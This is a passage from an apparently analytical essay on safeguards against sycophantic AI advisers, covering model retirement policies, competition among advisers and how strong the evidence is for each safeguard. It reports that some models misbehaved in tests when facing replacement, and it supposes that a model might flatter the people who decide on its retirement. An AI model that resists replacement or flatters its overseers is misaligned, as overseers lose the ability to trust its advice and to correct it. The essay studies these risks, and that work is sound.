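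The rule would be more useful if people could compare the old adviser with its replacement. Anthropic has made promises that could help with this, though it made them for other reasons. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 4, 2025), it promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model when retiring it and to record any preferences about future models, without promising to act on them.

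Anthropic gave four reasons for caring about model retirement: some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, some users value particular models, researchers want to study old ones, and models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic did not mention the danger of companies retiring models for giving unwelcome advice.

The first of those reasons could still affect advice, because a model that acted to avoid replacement might try to please the people who decide whether to replace it. This is only a possibility, since the behaviour that worried Anthropic appeared in fictional scenarios and was not flattery.

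Anthropic later went further for Claude Opus 3. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired the model on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users of its chatbot and, on request, to developers. It also gave the model a newsletter for its essays, which the model had requested. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for every model, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it runs.

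For other public models, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice. On November 23, 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on January 22, 60 days later. The general reason it gives for retiring models is that it needs to make room for new ones, and it acknowledges that researchers lose access for comparative studies. Because the weights are preserved, comparisons remain possible, but outsiders can't make them unless Anthropic runs the model again.

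A customer can do some of this itself. Sixty days is long enough for the bank to put several thousand questions to both the old model and its replacement and save the answers. The bank could then score the old model's forecasts as its loans came due, even after the model was retired. The results would come too late to prevent that retirement, but after several retirements they would show whether the bank tends to drop advisers that turn out to be right.

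Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, objects to companies' practice of retiring models, arguing that many models are strongly averse to it and that it harms their alignment. If that is right, a review would need to consider more than the quality of a model's advice. Keeping models in service would also cost money, whether or not their advice was good.

### Consulting several advisers

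A manager who distrusts one adviser can ask others, which costs little with AI. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, proved that competition can give a user advice almost as good as a perfectly aligned model's, even if no company shares her goals. The guarantee requires that some weighted mix of the companies' goals comes close to her own:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

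Here u(a, y) is the value to the user of taking action a when the true state of the world is y, and U₁ to Uₖ are the values to the k companies of the same action in the same state. The weights w can't be negative, c is a constant, and ε is the largest mismatch over all actions and states.

Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems made by drug companies. Suppose drug A would do her patient 0.6 units of good and drug B 0.5. The maker of A adds 0.2 to the value of its own drug and subtracts 0.2 from its rival's, so it values A at 0.8 and B at 0.3. The maker of B does the reverse, so it values A at 0.4 and B at 0.7. Both companies are biased, but their valuations average 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, the same as the doctor's own values.

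One version of the theory closely resembles an institution's purchase. The companies fix their models, and the user tries them all and signs up with the one that serves her best. If its advice were much worse for her than a perfectly aligned model's, any company could win her as a customer by offering the aligned model. If no company wants to, each must value the current outcome at least as highly as the one the aligned model would bring. Because her goals are a mix of theirs, the aligned model can't be much better for her either, and she loses at most 2ε by not having it.

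Flattery probably violates the condition. The drug makers' biases cancel because they pull in different directions, but if every company gains from telling users what they want to hear, any mix of the companies' goals will contain that bias. Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that all 102 models they compared favoured the user's leaning is consistent with such a shared bias. The proof also assumes that the user draws the right conclusions from what she hears and can tell which model serves her best. People who mistake flattery for objectivity can't do this.

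Collina and colleagues tested whether useful mixes exist by rewording a model's instructions in 100 ways and comparing the resulting film ratings with people's average ratings. The best weighted mix had less than a third of the squared error of the best single version, but the researchers set its weights using people's actual ratings, which an institution can do only if it already has many answers. A plain average did worse than the best single version, so the experiment doesn't support using a simple vote among advisers.

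*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users with different goals. If companies can tailor a model to each user, and a similar condition holds for each user separately, everyone gets advice nearly as good as an aligned model could give with the information all the companies share. If each company must offer everyone the same model, it may do better by giving users no information.

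One of their examples shows why. A single company knows which of two equally likely events will happen. A user gains 1 for acting on the right event, nothing for acting on the wrong one, and 2/3 for playing safe. If there is only one user and the company wants her to succeed, it reveals the answer and she gains 1. If there is also a second user, and the company benefits when that user plays safe, it stays silent because it can't tell one user without telling the other. Both users then play safe and gain 2/3.

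Personalised models may work less well in practice. Calacci found that models tended to agree more when they had information about the user, so the tailoring that helps in the theory can also lead to flattery. Collina and colleagues also found that models' opinions matched some groups less well than others. For instance, very conservative Americans were consistently the hardest political group to match.

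Consulting several advisers also makes it easier for a manager to find one that agrees. If each of three independent systems has a 50% chance of endorsing a bad plan, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will. An institution should therefore decide in advance how it will combine the answers, and pass every dissent on to the final decision-maker. Adding advisers also may not improve the advice, since Migrow and colleagues found that a second adviser can make the first less honest.

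### The risk of protecting a bad adviser

Safeguards for frank advisers can also protect bad ones. A 60-day notice rule in April 2025 would have forced OpenAI to keep HH, its flattering version of GPT-4o, in service for two months instead of three days. Georgetown Law's first proposal is that companies recall products whose dangerous sycophancy they can't stop, and such recalls need to be fast. A better rule would let an institution suspend an adviser immediately but require reasons and a review soon afterwards. If the institution gave no reasons, the adviser would automatically return to service.

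The burden of proof also affects which adviser the bank keeps. Suppose the bank may drop an adviser only after a test at the 5% significance level shows that it is worse than its rival. With 50 judgements from each, the test would detect a gap between 80% and 70% accuracy only about 31% of the time, so the worse adviser would usually stay. If the bank instead kept whichever adviser had the better record, it would choose the more accurate one about 88% of the time. Requiring 230 judgements is sensible before accusing a developer of selling an inferior product, but too strict for an ordinary choice between two advisers.

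Sycophancy tests can also reward too much disagreement. If the user is wrong in every question, a model that always disagrees gets full marks. The test should therefore include many questions in which the user is right, and count needless disagreement as an error. Forethought similarly warns that advisers that raise ethical concerns can become annoying or push an agenda.

An adviser can also be accurate but unaccountable. Voters can remove a minister but not a model or its developer, so an outside reviewer who could forbid a retirement would have power that nobody had elected her to use. Having her publish an opinion instead would avoid that problem. It would not stop a determined minister from retiring the model, but it would give legislators and voters a reason to question the minister.

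### Which safeguards have the best evidence

The table ranks the six safeguards from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Safeguard | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate chooser | Gujarat experiment; S&P's ratings rose when bond issuers began paying | The experiment combined several reforms |
| Random checks | The same experiment; Cheng and Reshidi's theory | They can reward exaggeration |
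| Scored outcomes | Theory; accurate analysts had better careers | Optimistic analysts did too |
| Sycophancy tests | Chen and colleagues' gains carried over to a hidden test | Buyers may ignore the scores |
| Several advisers | Proofs and small simulations | Flattery probably breaks the condition |
| Retirement rules | Britain's principles, whose effect is unclear | They can protect bad advisers |

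The order of the first two safeguards is uncertain because the Gujarat experiment tested them together. A separate chooser ranks higher only because the bond ratings also support it. The evidence for both comes from people, who can fear a check or the loss of a client. An AI model may not fear either, so these safeguards would have to work mainly through the developers who adjust it and the staff who choose it.

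Some safeguards are worth adopting even when the evidence for them is weak. Saving a retired model's forecasts costs a bank very little, and repeating a question without the user's opinion takes seconds. A review board for retirements costs much more and could do harm, so an institution should want better evidence before setting one up.
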